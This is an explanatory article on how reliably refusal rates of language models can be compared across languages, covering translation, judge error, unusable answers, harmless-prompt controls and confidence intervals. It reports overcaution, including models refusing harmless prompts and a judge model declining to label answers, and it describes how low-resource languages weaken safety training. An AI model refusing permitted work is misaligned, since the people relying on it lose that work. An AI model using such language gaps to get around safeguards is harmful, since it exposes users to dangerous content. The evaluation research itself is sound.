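# How reliable are refusal rates compared across languages? Translation quality, judge error and small categories

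## How a refusal rate is produced and what a language gap is taken to show

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to decline some requests, like one for instructions for making a poison or for a stranger's home address. To find out how well the training has worked, researchers send a model a list of such requests and count how often it declines. A benchmark is a list of this kind together with the rules for scoring the answers. The model's refusal rate is the share of its answers that count as refusals. Many benchmarks exist in several languages, and most sort their prompts (the requests as a user would type them) by type of harm, such as privacy, fraud or self-harm. A results table may therefore include a separate refusal rate for privacy prompts in Swahili.

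A lower refusal rate in another language sometimes means that safety training, which usually starts from English, did not carry over. It can also result from measurement error. Producing the rate takes a series of steps, several of which people or programs repeat for each language, and an error in any step can change the result.

### One prompt through the process

To illustrate the steps with a harmless topic, suppose a developer has forbidden a model to help with baking, and a benchmark designer wants to know whether the ban works in Somali as well as in English. The designer writes the prompt "Explain how to bake rye bread at home" and puts it in the category "bread". Other prompts go in "cakes" or "pastry".

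Benchmark designers usually start from existing prompts. Dahir (2026), in *SomaliBench Eval*, a test of four small models in English and Somali, took fifty prompts from each of two older English collections. One collection had no categories that Dahir could reuse, so Dahir categorized its prompts by keyword and spot-checked the result. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, built the benchmark MultiJail mostly from conversations in which people had tried to provoke a model into harmful answers. They kept the conversations' existing tags, and one prompt can have several. Tedeschi, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *ALERT*, an English benchmark, gave each prompt exactly one category. They generated more prompts from templates for small categories, so that each category had at least 100.

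The prompts are then translated. The Somali prompt has to ask for the same thing as the English one, and if the translator writes "bread" for "rye bread", the two requests differ slightly. Deng and colleagues hired native speakers. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *All Languages Matter*, translated the prompts of their benchmark XSafety with Google Translate and had professional translators proofread the output twice. For M-ALERT, the multilingual version of ALERT, Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Lost in Translation*, collected translations from several programs and kept the one that a quality-estimation program scored highest. Most of XSafety's English prompts are also translations, because thirteen of its fourteen categories come from a Chinese dataset.

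The model may then decline to discuss baking, supply a recipe, or produce an unusable answer that neither refuses nor helps. Its answer can depend on the settings. Dahir collected one answer per prompt at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely continuation, and placed an English instruction to be "helpful, harmless, and honest" before both the Somali and the English prompts. Friedrich and colleagues let their models sample among likely continuations, so a second run (one complete pass of the prompts through a model) could produce different answers to the same prompts.

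When there are thousands of answers to label, another language model or a classifier trained for the job nearly always decides which ones are refusals. Deng and colleagues machine-translated the answers into English and had OpenAI's GPT-4 label each one safe, unsafe or invalid. Friedrich and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a multilingual safety classifier from Meta. Dahir gave each prompt and its answer to a Claude model, which labelled the answer "refused", "complied" or "unclear".

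Averaging is the last step, and two formulas cover it:

refusal rate = answers that the judge labels as refusals ÷ all answers

language gap = refusal rate in English − refusal rate in the other language, for the same model

In Dahir's test, Google's Gemma-2-9B refused all 100 English prompts and 60 of the 100 Somali ones. Its refusal rates were therefore 1.00 and 0.60, and its language gap was 40 percentage points, the smallest of the four models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap, at 93 points, although most of its Somali non-refusals were unusable answers.

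An overall rate also depends on how many prompts each category holds. Tedeschi and colleagues weight each category by its number of prompts, which is equivalent to pooling all the answers. If the baking benchmark had 100 bread prompts with 90% refusals and 20 cake prompts with 50%, the overall rate would be 100 out of 120, or 83%, although the plain average of the two categories is 70%. Two languages get the same weights if they have the same number of prompts in each category. If the numbers differ, the overall rates can differ even if the refusal rate in each category is the same in both languages.

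Among the best-known multilingual benchmarks, MultiJail and XSafety report the share of unsafe answers as their headline figure, and M-ALERT reports the share of safe answers. The share of unsafe answers is close to a harmful-answer rate, which is the share of answers that give substantive help with the harmful request. None of these figures can be used as a refusal rate without further information, because an unusable answer lowers the refusal rate but does not raise the harmful-answer rate.

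### How large the benchmarks are

A fifth benchmark belongs in the comparison. Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaSafe*, gathered about 45,000 entries in twelve languages, some translated, some adapted to local culture and some written locally. The sizes differ a great deal:

| Benchmark | Year | Languages | Prompts per language | Categories | Average prompts per category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
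| MultiJail | 2023 | 10 | 315 | 18 | at least 17.5 |
| XSafety | 2023 | 10 | 2,800 | 14 | 200 |
| M-ALERT | 2024 | 5 | about 15,000 | 32 | about 469 |
| LinguaSafe | 2025 | 12 | about 3,750 | 23 | about 163 |
| SomaliBench | 2026 | 2 | 100 | 7 | 14.3 |

MultiJail's average of 17.5 prompts per category is a minimum, because a prompt with two tags counts in both categories. XSafety has exactly 200 prompts in every category. M-ALERT's 32 categories fall into six broader groups. The LinguaSafe figures come from dividing the total evenly across languages and categories, though the actual prompts may not be evenly distributed. LinguaSafe also includes harmless prompts that look risky, so it has fewer harmful prompts per category than the table shows. SomaliBench has 20 prompts in its largest category and 10 each for privacy and self-harm.

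One changed answer moves a SomaliBench privacy rate by ten percentage points, an XSafety category rate by half a point and the rate for an average-sized M-ALERT category by about a fifth of a point. For this reason, Dahir treats the category figures as directional.

### What the early benchmarks reported

MultiJail and XSafety both appeared in October 2023 and did much to establish the view that models are less safe in low-resource languages, meaning languages with little training text. For MultiJail, Deng and colleagues sorted languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Languages above 1% counted as high-resource and those below 0.1% as low-resource. In a pilot, they machine-translated 15 prompts into 30 languages and gave them to ChatGPT. About 11% of the answers were unsafe in the high-resource group, compared with 55% in the low-resource group.

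The main test used human translations into nine languages, three each from the high-, medium- and low-resource groups. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 0.63% of the English prompts, compared with averages of 4.3% for the high-resource languages, 11.3% for the medium and 14.9% for the low. GPT-4's figures were 0.95%, 3.6%, 4.1% and 10.2%, in the same order. Deng and colleagues concluded that speakers of low-resource languages were about three times as likely to run into harmful content as speakers of high-resource ones.

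For ChatGPT, that pattern depends heavily on one language. Bengali had an unsafe rate of 28.3%, while Swahili, also low-resource, had 7.9%, the same as Vietnamese, a high-resource language. Without Bengali, the low-resource average drops to about 8.3%, below the medium-resource average. The pattern for GPT-4 depends less on Bengali, since Javanese had a rate of 11.4%.

Wang and colleagues tested ten widely spoken languages and also found higher unsafe rates outside English. ChatGPT's unsafe rate was 1.0% in English and averaged 15.9% in the other nine languages, including 37.4% in Bengali. Across the four models they tested, the unsafe rate averaged 8.0% in English and 22.9% in the other languages. They noted that the three worst languages, Bengali, Hindi and Japanese, make up very little of the models' training text, and called for safety training in languages other than English.

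M-ALERT, which came a year later, covers only English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, so it provides no evidence about low-resource languages. It did show that models are not always safest in English. Mistral-Small gave safe answers to 93.5% of the English prompts and to between 95.7% and 96.9% of the prompts in each of the other four languages.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on MultiJail's prompts, using 61 configurations of model and sampling settings. In 22 of them, including all sixteen from the Grok family, the failure rate was highest in English. The conclusions drawn in 2023 are therefore best read as findings about the models of that year.

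Research on LLM safety has stayed mostly English. For *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024, all from conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and excluded the 28% that did not concern safety. English appeared nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the second most common language. English-only papers outnumbered all others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Of the English-only papers, 50.6% never named the language they studied, while every paper on other languages did. Yong and colleagues chose these venues because they considered them the most linguistically diverse in the field, so the imbalance may well be greater elsewhere.

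They also found that most other languages appear mainly as one column in a large multilingual comparison. A claim about safety in Javanese therefore probably rests on very few studies, and perhaps on a single translation and a single judge. A more recent review, *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026), still lists dataset availability and evaluation biases among the open difficulties.

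### Reliability, validity and two kinds of error

Two terms from educational and psychological testing, reliability and validity, apply to refusal rates. The reliability of a score is how far it would stay the same if someone replaced interchangeable parts of the test: other prompts of the same kind, another competent translation, another judge or another run. Its validity is whether it measures what people say it measures, which here is how safe a model is in a given language.

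Errors also come in two kinds, random error and bias. Random error raises the rate in some repetitions and lowers it in others, and it shrinks as the number of prompts grows. Bias shifts the rate in the same direction every time, and adding prompts doesn't remove it.

Suppose the model in the baking ban example declines 90% of requests in both English and Somali, but the judge misses one Somali refusal in ten and no English ones. The measured Somali rate is then about 81%, nine points below the English rate, even though the model behaves identically in the two languages. With 100 prompts, random error could easily shift that false gap by several points from one set of prompts to another, whereas with 15,000 it would stay close to nine points each time. The size of M-ALERT therefore protects well against random error, but not against the error introduced by a judge that is weaker in Italian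 than in English.

### The four premises

Anyone who reads a lower refusal rate in a language as weaker safety in that language relies on four premises:

1. A model that refuses harmful requests less often is less safe.
2. The difference between the two rates is larger than chance would produce.
3. The translated prompts ask for the same thing as the English prompts.
4. The judge labels answers equally accurately in both languages.

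Zhang and colleagues also criticize the use of a single success rate for attacks on models. They argue that such a rate cannot fully separate the possible reasons for an unsafe answer, which include a general weakness in the model, difficulty with the language, a corrupted translation and the choice of judge.

For refusal rates, the possible sources of a gap form a sum:

observed gap = difference in behaviour on equivalent prompts + effect of altered prompts + difference in labelling error + chance

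In an invented example, a model's long-run refusal rate is 90% on English baking prompts and would be 82% on Somali prompts that asked for exactly the same things, a difference in behaviour of 8 points. But the translator has made some of the prompts less clear, which lowers the Somali rate to 77% and adds 5 points to the gap. The judge gets the English rate right but misses some Somali refusals and arrives at 73%, which adds another 4. Finally, the particular prompts and answers in this run happen to give 91% in English and 71% in Somali, so chance adds the last 3. The published gap is 20 points, less than half of which is a difference in how the model treats the same requests.

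Any of the terms can also be negative. A clumsy translation may make a request sound more alarming than the original and so raise the refusal rate, and a judge may mistake incoherent text for a refusal. These errors can hide a real difference, so a gap of zero needs as much scrutiny as a large one.

The second premise is that chance does not account for the gap, the third is that altered prompts have a negligible effect, and the fourth is that labelling errors are the same in both languages. The first premise concerns what any remaining gap means. Even a perfectly measured gap is a difference in how often a model refuses, and whether it is also a difference in safety depends on what the model does when it does not refuse. The following sections test the premises in order, beginning with the answers that are not refusals.

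## Refusals, harmful answers and unusable answers

The first premise, that a model which refuses harmful requests less often is less safe, would hold if every answer other than a refusal gave harmful help. But some answers are unusable, because they are incoherent, off-topic or in the wrong language. If "usable" covers both refusals and harmful answers, the counts give two more rates besides the share of refusals among all answers:

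refusal rate among usable answers = refusals ÷ (refusals + harmful answers)

harmful-answer rate = harmful answers ÷ all answers

A third formula connects them:

harmful-answer rate = usable share of all answers × (1 − refusal rate among usable answers)

Suppose a model's English answers are all usable, and 90% are refusals and 10% are harmful. In Somali, half of its answers are gibberish, and the usable half has the same 90% refusals and 10% harmful answers. As a share of all answers, refusals drop from 90% to 45%, which makes the model look much less safe, while harmful answers drop from 10% to 5%, which makes it look safer.

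### Four small models in Somali

SomaliBench Eval, which Dahir published in May 2026, includes the label counts needed to calculate all three rates. It covers 800 answers from four open-weight models from 2024. Chance does not plausibly explain the gaps between the models' refusal rates in English and Somali. The smallest gap, Gemma's, is 40 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 50 points. Gemma refused 40 prompts only in English and none only in Somali.

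Because each row below covers 100 answers, the counts are also percentages of all answers.

| Model | Language | Refusals | Harmful answers | Unusable answers | Refusals among usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B | English | 83 | 17 | 0 | 83.0% |
| Aya-23-8B | Somali | 5 | 4 | 91 | 55.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | English | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Somali | 60 | 10 | 30 | 85.7% |
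| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Somali | 7 | 12 | 81 | 36.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | English | 96 | 4 | 0 | 96.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Somali | 25 | 4 | 71 | 86.2% |

The difference between the languages depends heavily on the rate:

| Model | English minus Somali refusals, all answers | English minus Somali refusals, usable answers | Somali minus English harmful answers |
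|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B | 78 points | 27 points | −13 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 40 points | 14 points | 10 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93 points | 63 points | 12 points |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 71 points | 10 points | 0 points |

Gemma refuses 60% of all the Somali prompts, but 85.7% when unusable answers are excluded. The same exclusion shrinks Qwen's gap between English and Somali from 71 points to about 10, and Qwen gives exactly as many harmful answers in Somali as in English. Judged by refusal rates, Aya is less safe in Somali, but it gives harmful answers to only 4% of the Somali prompts, compared with 17% of the English ones, so by that measure it is safer in Somali. Aya's developers do not list Somali among its 23 supported languages, which probably explains why 91 of its 100 Somali answers were unusable.

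The premise fits Gemma and Llama better, since each gave no harmful answers in English and ten or more in Somali. But the label "complied" covers any substantive content that responds to the request, however poor. When Dahir reread all 30 Somali answers with that label, only nine were coherent passages mainly in Somali, and all nine came from Gemma. The rest included short assertions, garbled or repetitive Somali, and technical text that mixed languages. Dahir did not score how much harm the answers could do, so some of the garbled ones may still contain something useful to an attacker.

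The labels look sound, though they were only lightly checked. The judge, a Claude model, declined to label 34 of the 800 answers because of its safety training, so Dahir, a native speaker of Somali, labelled those by hand. Twelve were English refusals, and the other 22 were Somali answers, of which two were refusals, three were harmful and 17 were unusable. Excluding the answers the judge declined to label would have removed a tenth of the harmful Somali answers.

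Dahir also checked a sample of 80 labels. Six belonged to the hand-labelled group, and Dahir agreed with the judge on all of the other 74, for a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 1. Dahir had translated the prompts and could see the judge's label and reasoning during the check. Only six of the 74 were harmful answers. Dahir thinks the score was perfect because these answers were easy to tell apart, and expects more disagreement where models comply partially or hedge.

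Dahir also names two features of the set-up that may widen the refusal gap. The English prompts come from well-known benchmarks, so they may be in the models' training data, while the new Somali translations are very unlikely to be. Every model except Aya also ran in a compressed form, which may harm performance in Somali more than in English.

### What each rate can support

Dahir accepts that a model that does not refuse clearly has failed its users, whatever the reason, and argues that counting unusable answers as successful safety behaviour would be as wrong as counting them as harmful. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *AfriGuard*, a benchmark for ten African languages and English. They found that models often fail to help only because their command of the language is inadequate, and they call this "incidental non-assistance rather than proper refusals".

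The objection is a good one, for two reasons. A person who writes about self-harm and gets gibberish back receives neither a refusal nor a pointer to help. A model's poor Somali is also a weak safeguard, because the next version may write it better. If all of Llama's Somali answers became usable and split between refusals and harmful answers in the same proportions as the 19 usable ones do now, its harmful-answer rate would rise from 12% to 63%. The same calculation gives about 14% for Gemma and Qwen. The split would surely change, but the calculation shows how much a low harmful-answer rate can understate the danger.

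The refusal rate over all answers supports the claim that people who send harmful requests in Somali get a recognizable refusal less often, which is how Dahir interprets the gap. Showing that they get more harmful help requires the harmful-answer rate, which measures how often a model provides such help at its current level of competence.

The rate among usable answers comes closest to measuring how a model treats requests it can handle, but it can rest on very few answers. Aya's Somali figure is based on nine, so changing one label would move it by about 11 points. The prompts that get usable answers may also be unusual, for example because they contain more English or technical words. A fair comparison would use the English answers to the same prompts, but the published totals do not allow this.

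A larger test also shows that a low harmful-answer rate can mislead on its own. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) studied models that use retrieval tools. The average harm rate of four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% across four lower-resource languages. An automated audit then sorted the harmless answers by type. Genuine refusals made up 70.1% of them in English and between 23.3% and 60.8% in six other languages, while failures made up 23.8% in English and between 37.5% and 71.2% in the other six.

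Some answers fit two groups because the model says it cannot help and then helps. Dahir's judge had to choose one label and was told to count a disclaimer followed by instructions as compliance. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) instead gives every answer two yes-or-no labels, one for refusal and one for unsafe compliance. An answer can therefore receive neither label, and contradictory answers can be identified because they receive both.

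Refusal rates can rank languages wrongly even when all the answers are fluent. In *Same violence, different answer*, Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) gave seven widely used models a scripted request in nine languages, in which a woman asks for help writing a letter of apology to a partner who wants to track her location. The researchers recorded whether the model wrote the letter and, separately, whether the reply named the partner's behaviour as control, countered her self-blame and treated the decision as hers. Two models never wrote the letter. The other five refused more than three times as often in English as in Chinese. The models refused less often in Catalan, French, Spanish and Russian than in English, but their replies in those four languages did more to recognize the woman's situation. The study shows that the content of an answer can matter more to the user than whether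 it counts as a refusal, although the result does not carry over directly to requests for malware, because this request is sincere, unlike most benchmark prompts.

### Harmless prompts as a control

A refusal rate near 100% is easy to achieve. Suppose the model under the baking ban answers every Somali message, including a question about mending a bicycle tyre, with "I can't help with that." It refuses every baking prompt without recognizing any of them. A model that understands no Somali has a harmful-answer rate of zero. Both problems show up on harmless prompts, which a safe and competent model should answer.

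Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, use such prompts to compute what they call refusal selectivity:

selectivity = refusal rate on harmful prompts − refusal rate on harmless prompts

They tested three of Dahir's four models in 23 languages, with 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in each. In English, Qwen refused 89.5% of the harmful prompts and 0.4% of the harmless ones, a selectivity of 89.1 points. In Yoruba, it refused 43.5% and 39.8%, a selectivity of 3.7 points. In Sinhala, it refused a similar share of the harmful prompts, 41.4%, but only 11.6% of the harmless ones, a selectivity of 29.8 points. Among the six low-resource languages, Qwen's refusal rate on harmful prompts was highest in Yoruba, but its selectivity there was second-lowest. Selectivity was lowest in Amharic, where Qwen refused 4.4% of the harmful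 prompts and 5.4% of the harmless ones.

The overall gap between high-resource and low-resource languages is wider after subtracting refusals of harmless prompts. Averaged over the three models, the refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones, a drop of 44 points. Selectivity, that rate minus the refusal rate on harmless prompts, fell further, by about 53 points (from roughly 87 to 34), because the models also refused more harmless prompts in the low-resource languages.

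Selectivity has a blind spot, however. Aziz and colleagues had their judge label only whether an answer was a refusal, so gibberish counts as a non-refusal for harmful and harmless prompts alike. They conclude that models often answer harmful requests in low-resource languages while still answering harmless ones. A low refusal rate on harmless prompts is weak evidence for the second half of that claim, as Dahir's own control shows. After the main test, Dahir gave the four models 50 harmless Somali prompts and labelled the answers by hand:

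| Model | Refused, harmful Somali prompts | Refused, harmless Somali prompts | Selectivity | On topic, harmless prompts | Helpful, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B | 5% | 34% | −29 points | 22% | 2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60% | 4% | 56 points | 62% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7% | 0% | 7 points | 6% | 2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25% | 12% | 13 points | 0% | 0% |

Llama refused none of the harmless prompts, but it was helpful on only 2% of them. Most of its unusable answers to harmful prompts therefore probably reflect poor Somali. Aya refused harmless prompts far more often than harmful ones, so even its few Somali refusals are doubtful evidence that it recognized harm. The selectivity column is only a rough guide because the two sets of prompts were not matched and had different labellers. The control had no English version, so a language gap in harmless refusals cannot be calculated.

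Matching harmless prompts to harmful ones matters because the refusal rate on harmless prompts depends on which prompts a designer picks. Aziz and colleagues took their harmless prompts from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, and their harmful prompts from collections made for safety testing, so the two sets differ in topic and vocabulary as well as in harm. Results were quite different with the harder controls in *TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark for African languages. Models often refused close to half of its harmless prompts, perhaps because of alarming words. The models also gave more off-target answers to harmless prompts in the African languages than in English.

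*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) uses minimal pairs, in which a harmless prompt is as close as possible to a harmful one. The instruction-tuned version of Olmo, an open model, refused 47.9% of the harmless prompts in Czech, 10.2% in Chinese and 6.5% in Amharic. Because these rates differ so much, a gap between languages on harmful prompts could reflect how cautious the model is in general in each language. A useful control therefore needs harmless prompts that match the harmful ones in topic, style and translation process in every language, including English.

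*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models in twelve South Asian languages with 500 prompts per language, 125 of them harmless. Mistral-7B refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi, 30.4% in Bengali and 24.0% in Odia. The judge, GPT-4o, labelled 12.4% of all 60,000 answers "ambiguous", meaning vague, self-contradictory, incomplete or nonsensical. The share of ambiguous answers ranged from 3% for Grok-3 to 30% for Qwen 1.5, and Qwen 1.5's share in Odia was 53.8%.

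Some of that ambiguity may come from the test's limit on answer length. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri capped answers at 200 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, so an answer in a language that needs more tokens per word reaches the cap after fewer words. In one of their published examples, the judge called a Kannada answer ambiguous because it was incomplete.

Nobody can calculate the three rates from the other labels. "Safe" includes appropriate refusals, so the "refusal" label misses some refusals. "Unsafe" includes factually incorrect answers, so a model that knows little about a topic may look dangerous. The published totals also combine results for harmful, harmless and deliberately tricky prompts.

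### Indirect refusals

Some answers that look unusable or evasive are refusals that the judge's rubric does not recognize. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, use pragmatics, the study of how people convey meaning in context, to distinguish explicit refusals from implicit ones. An explicit refusal contains a phrase that directly negates the requested action, such as "I can't write that." An implicit one leaves the reader to infer that the model has declined. When 16 models were given 200 harmful prompts, 90% of their refusals were explicit and 10% were implicit.

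That ratio may not hold in every language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an international exercise in which annotators reported that models avoided flat refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where a blunt "no" would seem impolite. When asked about creating malware, for instance, one model answered in English that this was unethical and described ethical software development, but in Farsi it offered only general information about developing software. The politeness explanation is the annotators' own, and only one person assessed the Farsi answers. The model may instead have misunderstood the Farsi request.

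Political restrictions, as well as manners, may cause models to deflect more in some languages. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that deflections made up 23% of answers to political requests in Chinese and 2% in English. It attributes the difference to the form that political restrictions take in the developer's home language. An audit that counted only explicit refusals would therefore have underestimated how often the models withheld help in Chinese.

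A strict rubric can turn such habits into a language gap. SomaliBench Eval counts an answer that redirects the user as a refusal but a generic deflection as unclear, and the malware answer in Farsi could count as either. If every unusable Somali answer had been an indirect refusal, Gemma's refusal rate would have been 90% and its gap 10 points, and Llama's gap would have been 12 points instead of 93. This extreme case is very unlikely, because Llama and Qwen also went off topic on the harmless control prompts, where there was nothing to refuse. Gemma went off topic on 38% of the harmless prompts, so poor Somali could explain its 30 unusable answers as well.

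Li and colleagues first label whether an answer gives the user what they asked for, regardless of any stated refusal or agreement, and only then how it declines. This order keeps differences in politeness from affecting the harmful-answer rate, because a tactful deflection and a blunt refusal both count as giving no help. Those differences can still affect the refusal rate, because someone who knows the language's conventions has to decide whether a speaker would take an evasive answer as a refusal or as a failure to understand the question.

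## Chance error when a category has few prompts

The second premise is that the gap between two refusal rates is larger than chance would produce. To test this, we first need to know how uncertain a single rate is. Suppose a model under the baking ban gets ten bread prompts in Somali and refuses eight. Its refusal rate is 80%, but with ten different bread prompts it might have refused six, or all ten. SomaliBench's categories are about this small, with 10 to 20 prompts each.

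### Why the prompts count as a sample

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. On this view, the ten bread prompts are a sample of all the ways people could ask for help with bread. The 80% is an estimate of the model's true refusal rate, which is its rate over that larger set.

One objection is that a benchmark has no sampling error, because its prompts are a fixed list that every model gets in full, not a sample from a larger set. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), a study of how to shrink benchmarks, takes a similar view. It treats each model's score on each item as fixed, so chance enters only through the choice of a subset, and all errors are zero once the subset contains every item. That suits its purpose of reproducing the score on the full benchmark.

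Which view is right depends on the claim. For programs that sort texts, Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, asks whether the available texts are a sample of those the program will process or all of them. If the claim is only that the model refused eight of these ten prompts, an interval adds nothing. But a claim such as "the model is weak on privacy in Swahili" is about requests that users will send, and hardly any of those are in the benchmark.

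A stronger form of the objection is that designers don't choose prompts at random. They take them from older collections or write them from templates, so the prompts may differ systematically from what users ask, and no interval corrects for that. The intervals below treat the prompts as a random sample, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

### The ordinary interval and its collapse at 100%

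A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that should capture the true rate in 95% of repetitions with fresh prompts. The share it actually captures is its coverage. The textbook version, also called the Wald interval, is

observed rate ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the observed rate and n the number of prompts. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent draws approximately follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve.

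With 8 refusals in 10, the standard error is 12.6 points and the interval runs from 55% to 105%, past the highest possible rate. With 10 refusals in 10, 1 − p is zero, so the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though a model with a true rate of 80% would refuse all ten prompts about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Adding prompts does not widen the interval if every result is still the same. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors in model output, gives the example of 180 identical results out of 180.

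### The Wilson interval

The ordinary formula calculates the standard error from the observed rate, which is why it breaks down at 100%. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, uses the true rate instead. It consists of every true rate t for which the observed rate would lie within 1.96 standard errors:

|p − t| ≤ 1.96 × √(t × (1 − t) ÷ n)

For 10 refusals in 10, p is 1. Squaring both sides gives (1 − t)² ≤ 3.84 × t × (1 − t) ÷ 10, and dividing by (1 − t) leaves 1 − t ≤ 0.384t. So t is at least 1 ÷ 1.384, or 72%. The general solution, with z = 1.96, is

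(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

As Anglin explains, the midpoint is now the rate one would get by adding about four imaginary answers, half of them refusals, to the real ones. This pulls the interval away from the observed rate and towards 50%, noticeably in a small category but almost not at all in a large one.

| Refusals | Observed rate | Ordinary interval | Wilson interval |
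|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 55% to 105% | 49% to 94% |
| 160 of 200 | 80% | 74% to 86% | 74% to 85% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 100 of 100 | 100% | 100% to 100% | 96% to 100% |

When a model refuses all n prompts in a category, the lower limit simplifies to n ÷ (n + 3.84), which is easy to calculate from a published table. For a category of ten prompts, the limit is about 72%, so refusing all ten is compatible with a model that answers more than a quarter of such requests.

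### Simulations of small benchmarks

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested whether the ordinary interval has problems beyond its failure at exactly 100%. They drew 100 true success rates at random, with every value between 0 and 100% equally likely. For each rate, they generated 200 artificial sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 sets. Because they knew the true rates, they could count how often each kind of interval contained them.

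At 100 questions, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and it did worse at the smaller sizes. The bootstrap, which builds an interval by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also contained the true rate less than 95% of the time. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval came close to 95% coverage at every size.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval. The Bayesian method starts by assuming that every true rate is equally likely, then updates that assumption with the counts. For 10 refusals in 10 prompts, its interval runs from about 72% to 99.8%, almost the same as Wilson's. The Clopper–Pearson interval never falls below its stated coverage, but it is wider than necessary, with a lower limit of 69% in the same case. The Bayesian method had an advantage in the main test because the simulated rates followed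 the distribution it assumes. When the researchers generated rates from other distributions, its intervals were too wide when there were few questions, but the problem faded as the number of questions grew.

Miller recommends the ordinary standard error for evaluations with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works well with thousands. They deliberately give no exact threshold because it depends on the data, including how close the true rate is to 0 or 100%. Refusal rates on plainly harmful prompts are often close to 100%.

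Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran simulations that include more such cases, with twelve true rates from 2% to 98%. The average coverage of 95% intervals was:

| Number of prompts | Ordinary | Bootstrap | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 69.4% | 95.6% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 79.7% | 95.9% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 87.8% | 95.2% |
| 80 | 90.1% | 90.4% | 96.0% |
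| 100 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 94.6% |

In the worst combination of true rate and sample size, the ordinary interval's coverage was 16.6%, against 90.8% for Wilson's. Coverage can fall this low because the ordinary interval shrinks to the single point 100% when a model refuses every prompt. A model with a true refusal rate of 98% refuses all of ten prompts 82% of the time, and each time the interval excludes the true rate. Coverage was higher when Arawjo drew small samples from real benchmark results, at 84.9% with 15 items and 94.9% with 100. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no results and advises strongly against the bootstrap below 100 items.

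A better formula gives a more accurate interval but does not reduce the uncertainty. Anglin calculated how many cases a 95% interval needs to reach a given precision, using a close relative of the Wilson interval. If the true rate is 90%, a margin of ten percentage points either side requires 40 cases, five points requires 145 and two and a half requires 562. If the true rate is 80%, the figures are 61, 245 and 983. By these figures, XSafety's 200 prompts per category give a margin of around five points, while an average MultiJail category has 17.5 prompts or slightly more, far fewer than a ten-point margin requires.

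### More runs cannot replace more prompts

Running the same prompts again costs little compared with writing and translating new ones, so evaluators may want to make up for a small category with repeated runs. How much this helps depends on where the variation comes from.

Each prompt has its own long-run probability of refusal. Between-prompt variance measures how much these probabilities differ from prompt to prompt. Within-prompt variance measures how much the answers to one prompt differ from run to run, averaged over prompts. Miller's decomposition then gives

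variance of the mean = between-prompt variance ÷ n + within-prompt variance ÷ (n × runs)

The number of runs appears only in the second term, so adding runs shrinks that term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged.

Suppose a model always refuses 70% of a large supply of bread prompts, never refuses 10%, and refuses the other 20% half the time. Its true refusal rate is then 80%. The variance between prompts is 0.11 and the variance within prompts is 0.05. They add up to 0.16, which is 0.8 × 0.2, the variance used in the usual standard error for a single run. That standard error therefore already includes both kinds of variation.

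| Prompts | Runs | Answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 12.6 points |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 11.0 points |
| 10 | unlimited | unlimited | 10.5 points |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 8.9 points |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 5.7 points |

Ten extra prompts reduce the uncertainty more than any number of extra runs. The second and last rows both involve 50 answers, but the uncertainty is almost twice as large when they come from only ten prompts. Treating the 50 answers from ten prompts as independent in the ordinary formula gives 5.7 points instead of 11.0. Miller warns against this pooling and advises averaging the runs for each prompt first, then calculating the standard error from those averages.

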